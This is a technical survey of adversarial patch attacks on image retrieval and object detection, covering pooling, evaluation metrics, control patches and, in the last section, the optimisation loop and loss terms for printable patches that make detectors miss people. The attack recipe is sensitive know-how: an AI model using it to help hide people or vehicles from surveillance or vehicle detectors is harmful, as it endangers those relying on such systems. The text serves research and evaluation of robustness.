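# Adversarial patch attacks on image retrieval and object detection

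## How image retrieval and object detection work, and what a patch changes

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers one region of an image and is optimised to make a computer vision model fail. A digital patch is added directly to the image file, while a printed patch is placed in the scene and photographed with it. Researchers first made patches to attack image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label, and later attacked image retrieval and object detection, which have more complicated outputs.

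Content-based image retrieval finds images in a collection by their visual content. The user supplies a query image, and the system returns the most similar images from the collection, called the gallery. Online shops use retrieval for product search, and robots use it to work out where they are. Re-identification (re-ID) is a form of retrieval that searches for the same person or vehicle across different cameras. Object detection finds the objects in a picture and draws a labelled box around each.

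Both tasks start with a backbone, a neural network that turns pixels into features. Models for different tasks often use the same backbone. The later steps work on the features, so a patch disrupts retrieval or detection by changing the features.

### From an image to a ranked list

*Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) describes the standard pipeline for retrieval with a convolutional network. The system first resizes the image so that its longer side has a fixed length. The backbone then produces a stack of grids, called feature maps or channels. Each channel responds to one kind of learned visual pattern, and the number at each position measures how strongly it responds to the corresponding part of the image.

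Pooling reduces every channel to one number. Maximum pooling keeps the largest response in the channel, and average pooling takes the mean. Radenović, Tolias and Chum (2017), in *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation*, proposed a family of operations that contains both, generalised-mean pooling (GeM). For a channel with responses x₁ to xₙ, none of them negative, it computes

f = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

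With p = 1 this is the average. As p grows, the largest response counts for more, and in the limit the result is the maximum. The network can learn p during training. The learned value was 2.32 for one backbone (AlexNet) and 2.92 for another (VGG), well away from both extremes. Mean average precision scores the quality of the ranked lists out of 100. On a standard image collection of Oxford buildings, AlexNet scored 67.7 with GeM, 62.2 with maximum pooling and 61.2 with average pooling.

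The pooled numbers, one per channel, form the embedding, a list of typically 256, 512 or 2,048 numbers that represents the image. The system scales the embedding to length one. Many systems also apply whitening, a linear transformation that reduces the weight of features that tend to occur together, and then rescale. The gallery images go through the same steps in advance. To answer a query, the system measures the distance from the query's embedding to every embedding in the gallery and sorts the gallery images from nearest to farthest. For embeddings of length one, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) give the same order.

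GeM is still a common baseline, for instance in *KnifeHunter* (2026), a system for matching photographs of knives in police work. The strongest systems now use foundation models, large networks trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. Some of these need no separate pooling formula. The retrieval tests in *DINOv3* (2025), for example, compare images by a single summary vector that the network itself computes. *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested old and new models on a search for 1,000 particular objects among some 100 million other images. Standard models from ten years earlier scored as low as 1.3% in mean average precision, and the best model scored 31.3%. Adding a second stage, which re-ranks a shortlist of the top results by comparing local details of the images, gave the best results overall. Re-ranking can correct the order of the shortlist, but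 it cannot recover an image that an attack has pushed off it.

### From an image to a set of boxes

The number of objects in a picture isn't known in advance, so a detector starts with far more candidate boxes than it needs. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network slides over the feature maps and evaluates nine reference boxes, of three sizes and three shapes, at each position. About 2,400 positions give more than 20,000 candidates. The network gives each one an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains an object of any kind rather than background. The highest-scoring candidates go on to a second stage, which assigns a class and adjusts the edges of the box.

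*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the YOLO family of detectors and dropped the separate proposal stage. Its network divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. Each box has a confidence, and each cell has a set of class probabilities that apply if it contains an object. A box's score for a class is its confidence multiplied by its cell's probability for that class. For example, a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell with probability 0.9 for "person" scores 0.72 as a person. An attacker can therefore lower the score by reducing either factor, and reducing the confidence lowers the box's score for every class at once.

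The standard measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes have in common divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes are both 10 × 10 pixels and one lies 5 pixels to the right of the other, they share 50 pixels and together cover 150, which gives an IoU of one third. Ren and colleagues also used IoU in training. They counted a reference box as an object if its IoU with a real object's box was above 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every real object's box was below 0.3.

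Several candidates usually land on the same object. The detector first discards all boxes whose score lies below a threshold. Non-maximum suppression then takes the box with the highest remaining score, keeps it, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. (Implementations usually do this separately for each class.)

To hide a pedestrian, a patch has to push every box around them below the detection threshold. Suppose three boxes around one pedestrian score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. Normally the first box survives and suppresses the other two. If the patch lowers only the first score to 0.3, that box no longer suppresses the others, and the box at 0.8 takes its place.

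Many recent detectors have no suppression step. *TrackFlood* (2026), a study of attacks on tracking systems, describes the two main designs. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 still evaluate a dense grid (8,400 positions for a 640 × 640 image), but they learn during training to give one box per object. RT-DETR produces a fixed set of 300 predictions and learns to do the same through training that matches predictions to objects one to one. These detectors still discard predictions that score below a threshold, so a patch can hide an object by lowering its scores.

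### The patch and the mask formula

If x is the original image, d the pattern and m a mask with the value 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, the attacked image is

x' = x(1 − m) + d m,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Inside the mask nothing of the original remains. Outside it nothing has changed. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give the formula in this form, with other letters, and contrast it with the older kind of attack, x' = x + d, in which the attacker adds a faint perturbation to the entire image.

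A faint perturbation can change every pixel, but only slightly. Researchers usually state the largest permitted change as a fraction of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A patch is confined to one region, where it can change pixels by any amount. If it is one tenth as wide and one tenth as high as the picture, it covers 1% of the pixels. People can see the patch, but this matters less where nobody looks at the images one by one.

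In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two current models that recognise a place by retrieving photographs of it. Under a very faint perturbation, at most 1/255 per pixel, the models ranked a correct image first for no more than 0.2% of queries on four benchmarks. The attack requires full knowledge of the model and exact control of its input pixels. The study did not cover patches or physical attacks, so its results don't show what a sticker on a wall could do.

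*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the patch as a distinct method. Earlier work had used printed spectacles to fool face recognition and stickers to fool sign classifiers, but had tailored each pattern to one face or object. Brown and colleagues trained a single pattern over many images, at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in new scenes. Such a pattern is called a universal patch, whereas an attacker computes an image-specific patch separately for each image. VGG16, one of the five models used to train the patch, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, the label became "toaster" at 99%. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which fooled the classifiers far less often. The patch had some effect on a commercial phone app that they had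 not trained on, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues attributed the result to the classifier's task. A classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to detect the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. They expected a detector to be harder to disturb, reporting a toaster where the patch lay and treating the rest of the picture as before. Sharma and colleagues likewise observe that patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors, because a detector scores many regions and one conspicuous spot does not determine every score.

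That holds for patches designed to attack a classifier, but a detector's design does not confine a patch's influence to the pixels it covers. In Faster R-CNN, each objectness score uses information from a window 171 or 228 pixels wide, depending on the backbone. In the original YOLO, every box prediction uses features from the whole image. A patch optimised against the detector itself can exploit this to affect predictions beyond the area it covers.

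### Why one region can dominate an embedding

With maximum pooling, a patch at one position can determine the output of a whole channel. For example, take a channel with four positions and responses of 1, 2, 1 and 2, where a patch covers the last position and raises its response from 2 to 10. Maximum pooling reduces this channel to 2 before the attack and to 10 afterwards. The output would stay at 10 even if the picture at the other three positions changed completely, as long as no response there exceeded 10.

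The system rescales the embedding to length one, so a change in the channel matters only relative to the others. The example therefore includes a second channel with the same responses, 1, 2, 1 and 2, which the patch does not affect. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity between the two-number embeddings before and after the attack, where 1 means no change.

| Pooling | Attacked channel before | Attacked channel after | Similarity of old and new embedding |
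|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2 | 10 | 0.83 |
| GeM, p = 3 | 1.65 | 6.32 | 0.86 |
| Average | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.93 |

Averaging dilutes the patch without removing it, and GeM at a typical p behaves more like the maximum than the average. A real embedding has hundreds of channels, so raising one would move it very little, but an optimised pattern can raise many at once. The patch's position hardly matters, because maximum pooling discards the location of each response, as *Particular object retrieval with integral max-pooling of CNN activations* (2015) points out. This makes the embedding equally tolerant of objects and patches that shift within the frame.

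Maximum pooling also limits the attacker. A patch can try to add a new maximum anywhere, but it can lower an existing one only if it covers the place where the strongest response arose or is close enough to influence it. A patch in a corner therefore mostly adds false evidence and leaves the true evidence intact. This reasoning applies only loosely to foundation models with a learned summary vector, where the weight of each region depends on the picture, so a patch's influence on them has to be measured experimentally.

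### A changed order and a lost score

Retrieval fails when a wrong image ranks above the correct one. Suppose the correct gallery image is at distance 0.6 from the query and the nearest wrong one is at 0.7. A patch on the query moves its embedding, changing these distances to 0.9 and 0.8, so the wrong image now ranks first. In another gallery, where the nearest wrong image ends up at 1.1, the same patch on the same query would leave the correct image first. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the main difference from classification, since an image's rank depends on the query and all the other candidates, whereas a classifier labels each image independently. Gallery size also matters, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain wrong images that closely resemble the correct one.

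A retrieval system has no class score for an attacker to lower, so Kira and colleagues designed their attack to increase the query's distance to the nearest correct image minus its distance to the nearest wrong ones. They then judged success by ranking the attacked query against the full database.

Detection fails when an object's score falls below a threshold chosen by whoever sets up the detector. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), for example, ran its YOLO11 detectors at whichever threshold best balanced missed and false detections on a validation set. A patch that lowers a person's score from 0.72 to 0.27 hides that person at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.25. Claims that a patch defeats a detector therefore mean little without the threshold, as retrieval claims do without the gallery.

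The failures also look different to an operator. A search engine always returns a full list, so a successful attack produces wrong pictures, which a person may notice. A detector that misses an object returns nothing for it, as if the object were not there.

### What the attacker knows and controls

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters, and can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all, and commonly builds the patch on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target. In a semi-white-box attack, the attacker needs the model while training a second network, the patch generator, and can then produce patches without it. Many papers also use the term "grey-box", which has no fixed meaning. Sharma and colleagues use it for semi-white-box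 attacks, while *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses it for patterns made on one model and tried on another.

Tolias and colleagues studied another form of partial knowledge, in which the attacker knows a search engine's backbone but not its pooling method or the size to which it shrinks images. They optimised the attack for several pooling methods or several sizes together. They also blurred the image during optimisation, because adversarial patterns tend to consist of fine detail, which different ways of shrinking an image treat differently. The attacker in their scenario is a user who wants the results for a private photograph without showing it to the search company, and so submits an altered picture of a flower instead.

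Retrieval attacks differ in what the attacker controls as well as what the attacker knows. The attacker may control the query or part of the gallery. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of a seller who alters a product photograph so that it ranks higher in other people's searches, and an intermediary who alters a customer's query on its way to the shop. Kira and colleagues let the attacker change only the query. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) instead assumes that the attacker can write to the gallery, need not control any query, and tries to plant one item that appears in the results of as many searches as possible.

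Guesmi and colleagues also distinguish between control of the file and control of the scene. An attacker who controls the file can set every pixel exactly. One who controls only the scene can put up a printed pattern but cannot touch the camera or the software behind it, and has to accept whatever distance, angle and light the camera provides. Experiments often combine full knowledge of the model with control of the scene alone. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), the attacker knows the detector completely, optimises the patch on a computer to lower the objectness score, and then prints it and places it in view of an aerial camera. The experiment assumes full knowledge to estimate the worst that a printable patch could do, so an attacker without access to the model should expect a weaker effect.

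## Measuring the damage to rankings and detections

Researchers measure a patch's effect by scoring a system with and without it. Retrieval and detection studies both commonly report mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision, the share of returned results that are correct, with recall, the share of all correct results that the system returns. The two fields use almost the same formula but apply it to different kinds of list, so their scores cannot be compared.

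### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose the gallery holds R images that are relevant to a query, meaning that they show the right person, object or place. Average precision (AP) takes the precision at the rank of each relevant image and averages these values:

AP = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + R/r_R) / R,

where r₁ is the rank of the highest-placed relevant image, r₂ the rank of the next, and so on.

Four relevant images at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5 give an average precision (AP) of (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.888. If a patch on the query moves them to ranks 3, 8, 15 and 40, AP falls to (1/3 + 2/8 + 3/15 + 4/40) / 4 = 0.221. AP gives the most weight to the top of the list. Starting from the original ranking, moving only the last relevant image from rank 5 to rank 40 would lower AP to 0.71, while inserting one wrong image at rank 1, pushing every relevant image down one place, would lower it to 0.61.

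Retrieval mAP is the mean of AP over all queries. It depends on the choice of queries and on the rule for what counts as relevant. Tolias and colleagues, for example, used all 70 queries of the revised Oxford and Paris landmark benchmarks in the "Medium" setting, one of the benchmarks' three relevance rules.

Rank-k accuracy is the share of queries with at least one correct image among the first k results. In the example, the patch makes the query fail at rank 1 but not at rank 5, because a relevant image is still at rank 3. Rank-1 accuracy, which some papers call Recall@1, is often higher than mAP because a query needs only one correct match to succeed. Before any attack, a person re-ID model in *Query Attack via Opposite-Direction Feature* (2018) had a rank-1 accuracy of 88.56% and an mAP of 70.28%.

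Rank-k accuracy cannot fall as k grows, which readers can use to check published tables. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports results with an adversarial patch of 0.9% under the heading "1st" and 0.3% under "10th", so the "10th" column cannot be rank-10 accuracy in the usual sense.

All these measures require knowing which gallery images are relevant, which an outsider testing a commercial search engine doesn't know. For its test of Google's image search, *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) instead measured how often the images returned for a clean query were missing from the results for the altered query. This measures change rather than error, since equally good images may have replaced the missing ones.

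Counts of wrong results also depend on how many images a search returns. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) counted every returned image from the wrong category as a failure. On one dataset, their baseline searches returned 300 images each, while searches in a gallery enlarged with altered copies returned 600, so they compared the odds of failure instead of the raw counts.

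### Scoring a set of boxes

Evaluating a detector starts with deciding which boxes are correct. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object's box reaches a set limit, often 0.5. Each real object can be matched only once, so a second box on the same person counts as false. The evaluation then pools all boxes of one class from all test images and sorts them by confidence score. Computing precision and recall at each step down this list gives the precision-recall curve, and AP is the area under it. Without interpolation, AP is the sum of the precisions at each correct box, divided by the number of real objects. An object that no box matches adds nothing to the sum.

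Suppose a test contains four people. The detector finds them with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.55, and produces one false box at 0.60. Two of the people then put on patches, which lower their scores from 0.90 to 0.30 and from 0.55 to 0.04.

| Position in the list | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, person | 0.95, person |
| 2 | 0.90, person | 0.85, person |
| 3 | 0.85, person | 0.60, false box |
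| 4 | 0.60, false box | 0.30, person |
| 5 | 0.55, person | 0.04, person |
| Average precision | (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.95 | (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.888 |

AP falls only from 0.95 to 0.888. But if the operator has set the detector to report boxes scoring at least 0.5, it now finds two people instead of four, which halves recall. It misses both people with patches, so the attack succeeded in 100% of attempts.

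The results differ so much because AP depends only on the order of the boxes. If a patch halved all five original scores, the order would stay the same and AP would remain at 0.95, although no box would then reach 0.5. AP drops more when a weakened detection falls behind many false boxes. With 100 further false boxes scoring between 0.04 and 0.30, AP in the attacked case would be 0.70.

AP also depends on interpolation and score cut-offs. Many evaluation tools interpolate, replacing each precision with the highest precision at the same or a higher recall, which would raise the attacked result from 0.888 to 0.90. Some also discard boxes below a minimum score before calculating AP. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove the box for the person detected at 0.04 and lower the uninterpolated result to 0.69.

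Detection mAP is the mean of AP over all object classes, so it can hide an attack on one class. If a detector has 80 classes and a patch reduces its AP for people from 0.60 to zero, mAP falls by less than 0.01. Attack studies therefore often give AP for the target class alone. *The Translucent Patch* (2020), which describes a sticker for the camera lens, reports that AP for stop signs, the target class, fell from 95.17% to 52.7%, while AP for the other classes was 82.69%.

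Some studies also average mAP over several IoU thresholds, which penalises inaccurate boxes as well as missing ones. In *Eigenpatches* (2023), patches lowered a person detector's mAP from about 0.73 to 0.46 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 fell from 0.71 to 0.35.

### Why the two kinds of mAP cannot be compared

| | Retrieval mAP | Detection mAP |
|---|---|---|
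| What the list contains | All gallery images, in a separate list for each query | All predicted boxes of one class, from all test images together |
| What counts as correct | The image shows the right person, object or place | The box has the right class and overlaps a real object enough |
| What the mean covers | Queries | Classes, and sometimes IoU limits |
| Correct items the system never returns | None, if it ranks the whole gallery | Objects without a matching box, which count as zero |

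Both worked examples include an AP of 0.888 because the correct results in both lists are at positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. This is the search engine's AP before the attack, but the detector's AP after an attack that hid half the people. A patch that lowers retrieval mAP by 30 points is therefore not necessarily stronger or weaker than one that lowers detection mAP by 30 points. When researchers test the same patch on both tasks, each result needs its own baseline and control.

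### Attack success and the threshold

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. For a patch that hides people, an attempt succeeds if no sufficiently accurate box for the person scores above the detection threshold. In the example, the success rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.5. It falls to 50% at 0.25, because the detector still reports the person whose box scores 0.30, and to zero at 0.02. Only the threshold changes between these cases, so a study must report it with the success rate.

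*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) measured how the threshold affects the share of people that detectors miss, using digital patches on people. GDINO-Tiny missed 4.5% of them at a threshold of 0.1 and 81.2% at 0.4. For YOLO11s, the miss rate rose only from 67.2% at 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. Two detectors can therefore look equally vulnerable at one threshold and very different at another, so a curve over several thresholds is more informative than a single result.

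Researchers choose thresholds in various ways. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used 0.4, the point where precision and recall were equal on clean images. At that threshold, their best patch reduced the detector's recall from 100% to 26.46%. Recall started at 100% because they treated the detector's own detections on the clean images as the correct answers, so 26.46% is the share of those detections that remained.

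Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, reported both AP and success rates, because AP needs no chosen threshold and success rates are easier to interpret. They counted an attack as a full success if the detector drew no box for the person, and as a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person. In their tests of printed clothing, AP showed a larger effect than success rates did, because the detectors often split the people they did find into several fragmentary boxes.

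*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The score of the class that the detector originally rated highest must drop by at least 0.25 and end at 0.10 or less. In the worked example, the fall from 0.55 to 0.04 would pass, but the larger fall from 0.90 to 0.30 would fail because it ends above 0.10, even though it hides the person at the usual threshold.

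A success rate also combines different failures, which Liang and colleagues separated into no box, a box around the patch and a box somewhere else. They tested detectors alongside small vision-language models, which receive a written request such as "detect the person" and answer with the coordinates of a box. Some of these models returned a box almost every time, so an attack could usually only move it. For one of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, the success rate was 20.1% when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct and 95.6% when it needed 0.9. Reports of success rates therefore need to state the IoU limit as well as the score threshold.

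Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because the software that uses the output can detect when it receives no box. But a missing box indicates an error only if the image is known to contain a person, as in their tests, where every image contained exactly one. In surveillance footage of a corridor, a missing box could also mean that the corridor is empty.

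### Confidence measures for printed tests

Experiments with printed patches often report how far the detector's confidence fell rather than how many objects it missed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* uses two such measures. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced both in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* for patches on and around cars.

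The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) applies to digital tests, where the same image exists with and without the patch. If s is an object's objectness score in the clean image and ŝ its score in the patched one, then

AORR = average of (s − ŝ) / s over all detected objects.

A higher value means a stronger attack. If we treat the scores of the two people with patches in the worked example as objectness scores, the reductions are 67% and 93%, and AORR is 80%.

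In a printed test, no two frames are identical apart from the patch, because the light, the camera and the car all change slightly between recordings. The objectness score ratio (OSR) therefore compares averages over two separate sets of frames:

OSR = (mean score of the car in frames with the patch) / (mean score in frames without it).

Here a lower value means a stronger attack, and 1 means no effect.

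Neither measure shows whether the detector missed anything. At a threshold of 0.5, an object whose score falls by 40%, from 0.95 to 0.57, is still detected, while one whose score falls by only 18%, from 0.55 to 0.45, is missed. Because OSR is an average, it also hides how scores vary across frames. Suppose a car scores 0.9 in every clean frame and OSR is 0.5. The printed patch may have lowered the score to 0.45 in every frame, or to zero in half of them and not at all in the rest. At the same threshold, the detector would miss the car in every frame in the first case and in half of them in the second.

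To fill this gap, Du and colleagues also calculated a normalised detection rate, which is the share of patched frames in which the car's score reaches a given threshold, divided by the same share for clean frames. At a threshold of 0.5, this rate is 0 if all patched frames score 0.45, and 0.5 if half of them keep their original score and the rest fall below the threshold. They plotted the rate over a range of thresholds, so readers can look it up for the threshold their own system uses.

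### Control patches

Any patch on an object hides part of it, which alone can cause a failure. To isolate the effect of the optimised pattern, researchers compare the patch with a control, a harmless patch of the same size in the same place. Different controls rule out different explanations. A plain grey patch shows the effect of covering alone. Random noise adds the fine detail and strong contrasts that many adversarial patches have. An ordinary picture, such as the toaster photograph that Brown and colleagues pasted into their scenes, tests whether any eye-catching image would have the same effect.

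Wu and colleagues used all three. Their ordinary picture was a detail from a Georges Seurat painting that resembled one of their patches. For their printed posters, they added an even closer control by holding the optimised patch upside down, which kept the same colours and textures. The upside-down patch performed poorly, which suggests the attack depended on the particular pattern and not on its general look.

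The table shows results from digital tests, in per cent. Lower values mean more damage.

| Test | Measure | No patch | Control patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, people, a version of Faster R-CNN | AP | 78.7 | 45.9 (grey), 47.9 (painting), 53.0 (noise) | 24.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, people, YOLOv2 | AP | 63.6 | 48.0 (grey), 43.4 (painting), 52.0 (noise) | 10.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, horses | AP | 84.5 | 22.7 (grey) | 27.9 |
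| Thys and colleagues, people | Recall at threshold 0.4 | 100 | 87.1 (noise) | 26.5 |
| *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, patch on car roof | mAP | 56.2 | 20.0 (noise) | 6.0 |
| *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* | Retrieval mAP | 90 | 75 (random patch) | 0.4 |

In the row for horses, a patch trained to hide them lowered AP from 84.5 to 27.9, but a grey patch lowered it further. Without that control, the trained patch would have looked like a powerful attack. In a similar but less extreme case, Thys and colleagues optimised a patch only against the "person" class score, and it left recall at 77.58%, less than ten points below recall with random noise.

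With the patch on the roof, random noise accounts for 36 of the 50 mAP points lost in the aerial study, so these figures don't support the study's claim that its optimised patterns caused most of the drop. Measured by AORR, however, the random pattern had less than half the effect of the optimised one (29% against 73%). Covering the roof can therefore appear to be the main cause or a minor one depending on the measure, which is a reason to report the random-pattern control on every measure used.

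In retrieval, covering part of an image may do little harm by itself. De Silva and colleagues found that erasing a region led to roughly the same odds of failure as changing the image's contrast. The random patch in the face study lowered mAP by 15 points, a small part of the total loss.

One way to remove the effect of covering is to subtract the control's failure rate from that of the optimised patch. Liang and colleagues instead propose a conditional attack success rate, which considers only the images where the model still finds the person behind a grey patch:

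conditional success rate = failures with the adversarial patch among these images / number of these images.

Suppose a detector misses 25 of 100 people when they carry a grey patch and 70 when they carry the adversarial one, including the same 25. The raw success rate is 70%. Subtraction gives 45%, but this counts the 25 people hidden by the grey patch as failures of the adversarial patch. The conditional rate includes only the 75 people detected with the grey patch. The adversarial patch hides 45 of them, or 60%. Liang and colleagues point out that raw rates can also penalise precise models, because a tightly fitting box is more likely to fall below the IoU limit when the middle of the person is covered. However, the conditional rate scores each model on a different set of images. On 999 street scenes, one model found the person behind the grey patch in only 305, so its conditional rate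 excludes the other 694.

A test without a control patch cannot show how much of the damage comes from the adversarial pattern and how much from covering part of the object. MohajerAnsari and colleagues photographed bottles with a printed patch under four conditions. The detector recognised the bottle with a confidence above 0.90 without the patch. With the patch, its top prediction was "chair", "tvmonitor" or, in two cases, "bottle" with a wrongly placed box. They did not photograph the bottles with a plain sticker of the same size, so part of this effect may come from covering the bottle. The scores in the two "bottle" cases, 0.41 and 0.81, would also have failed the strict rule used in their digital tests. Du and colleagues compared patched cars only with bare ones in their printed tests. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced objectness by 29% in one location and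 51% in the other, so a printed random pattern would probably have had some effect too.

### What a report must state

Similar descriptions of a patch can mean very different sizes. Take a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 300 high. Liang and colleagues made the side of the patch half the shorter side of the box, which gives 50 × 50 pixels, or 8% of the box's area. *Eigenpatches* uses 0.75 times the longer side, which gives 225 × 225 pixels, about twenty times the area and wider than the person. Size can strongly affect the results. In the face study, mAP under attack rose from 0.3% to 60% when the patch became three times smaller.

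A large number of frames can also make a test look broader than it was. Du and colleagues recorded 1,084 frames with patches in a car park, but these showed only three cars. Successive frames of one car are nearly identical and do not show how the patch would work on other cars.

A reader needs the following to judge a claim that a patch defeats a system:

- the area of the patch, as a share of the object and of the whole image, and its physical size if printed;
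- its placement, on the object or beside it, and whether the position was fixed in advance or searched for in each image;
- the score threshold and IoU limit for a detector, or the value of k and the size of the gallery for a retrieval system;
- the clean score on the same images, and whether people or the tested model itself supplied the correct answers;
- the result for a control patch of the same size in the same place, printed on the same material if the test used prints;
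- the number of separate scenes and of different people or objects, given apart from the number of frames.

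## Optimising a patch that makes a detector miss an object

Making a patch uses the same mathematics as training a detector. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its output is right for a fixed set of pictures. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels until the output is wrong.

### The optimisation loop

Thys and colleagues published a version that many later studies follow. Their target was YOLOv2, and their training pictures came from Inria, a collection of pedestrian photographs. They first ran the detector on the unaltered pictures to get a box around each person, so they needed no hand-made labels. They then filled a patch with random pixel values and repeated four steps:

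1. paste a copy of the patch onto every person at a fixed position relative to the box, with random changes to its angle, size, brightness, contrast and noise;
2. run the detector on the altered pictures;
3. calculate the loss, a single number that is high if the detector still finds people;
4. calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel of the patch (the gradient), and shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.

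The fourth step needs a usable gradient for every operation between the patch and the loss. Non-maximum suppression only keeps or deletes boxes and provides no such gradient, so attacks normally use the scores that the network produces before it. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) needed about 3.5 hours per patch to run the loop against YOLOv10 on one high-end consumer graphics card.

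### Which score to lower

Thys and colleagues optimised patches to lower the objectness score, the "person" class score or the product of the two. The detector's recall was 26% with objectness, 39% with the product and 78% with the class score. Lowering the class score tends to replace "person" with another class instead of removing the box. One patch made with the product resembled a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector whose training data contain no teddy bears.

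Many newer detectors have no objectness score. Bayer, Münch and colleagues attacked 28 detectors in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), and chose which score to lower based on each detector's design. For YOLOv7 they lowered the highest objectness score. For YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS and the transformer detector RT-DETR they lowered the highest class score of any box. YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs, one that gives a single box per object and one that gives several, so they lowered the sum of the highest scores from both.

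In every case they took the raw score before the sigmoid, the function that converts it to a value between 0 and 1. When the sigmoid outputs s, its slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at s = 0.99. A loss calculated after the sigmoid would therefore give almost no gradient for the highest-scoring boxes, whose scores the attacker most needs to lower.

Lowering scores also leaves a gap that the usual measures hide. If the well-fitting box around a pedestrian disappears, a looser box with a moderate score may replace it. A test with an IoU limit of 0.5 may then record a miss, although a car that received the looser box would still brake. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, tried lowering only the IoU between the predicted and the real box. It fell to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high enough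 for the detector to report the person. They therefore multiplied all three quantities:

L = average over images of max (objectness × class score × IoU),

where the maximum covers the ten boxes with the highest scores, and the IoU refers to the largest person in the picture.

Cao and colleagues also introduced a stricter success rate, under which a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches them. They made patches using YOLOv2 and tested them on YOLOv3. With T-SEA, an earlier method that lowers only objectness, the usual success rate was 52.3% and the strict one 36.2%. With the new loss, the rates were 67.4% and 50.2%. The usual rate is calculated per person and the strict one per image, with an image counting as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. A crowded image therefore gives the attacker several chances to succeed under the strict rate.

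### The standard loss

Thys and colleagues combined the detector's score with two terms that keep the patch printable:

L = L_obj + α L_nps + β L_tv.

The weights α and β were set by experiment. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, so each step lowers the score of whichever box currently scores highest.

L_nps is the non-printability score. For every pixel p of the patch, it measures the distance to the nearest colour c that the printer can produce, and adds up these distances:

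L_nps = Σ over pixels of min over printable colours of |p − c|.

In a greyscale example with printable values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 adds nothing to the printability term and a pixel of 0.7 adds 0.2. The list of printable colours ties the patch to one printing process. To avoid this, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas dropped the term in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*. They randomly scaled and shifted the patch's colours during optimisation instead, so that the patch would tolerate the errors of different printers.

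L_tv is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

L_tv = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²).

A pixel that matches its neighbours adds nothing to this term, while a white pixel (1) whose two neighbours in the formula are black (0) adds √2, or about 1.41. Without the term, the optimiser tends to produce fine noise, which a camera can easily blur away. Neither term makes the patch look like an ordinary picture, but some researchers achieve this with generative networks.

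### Expectation over transformation

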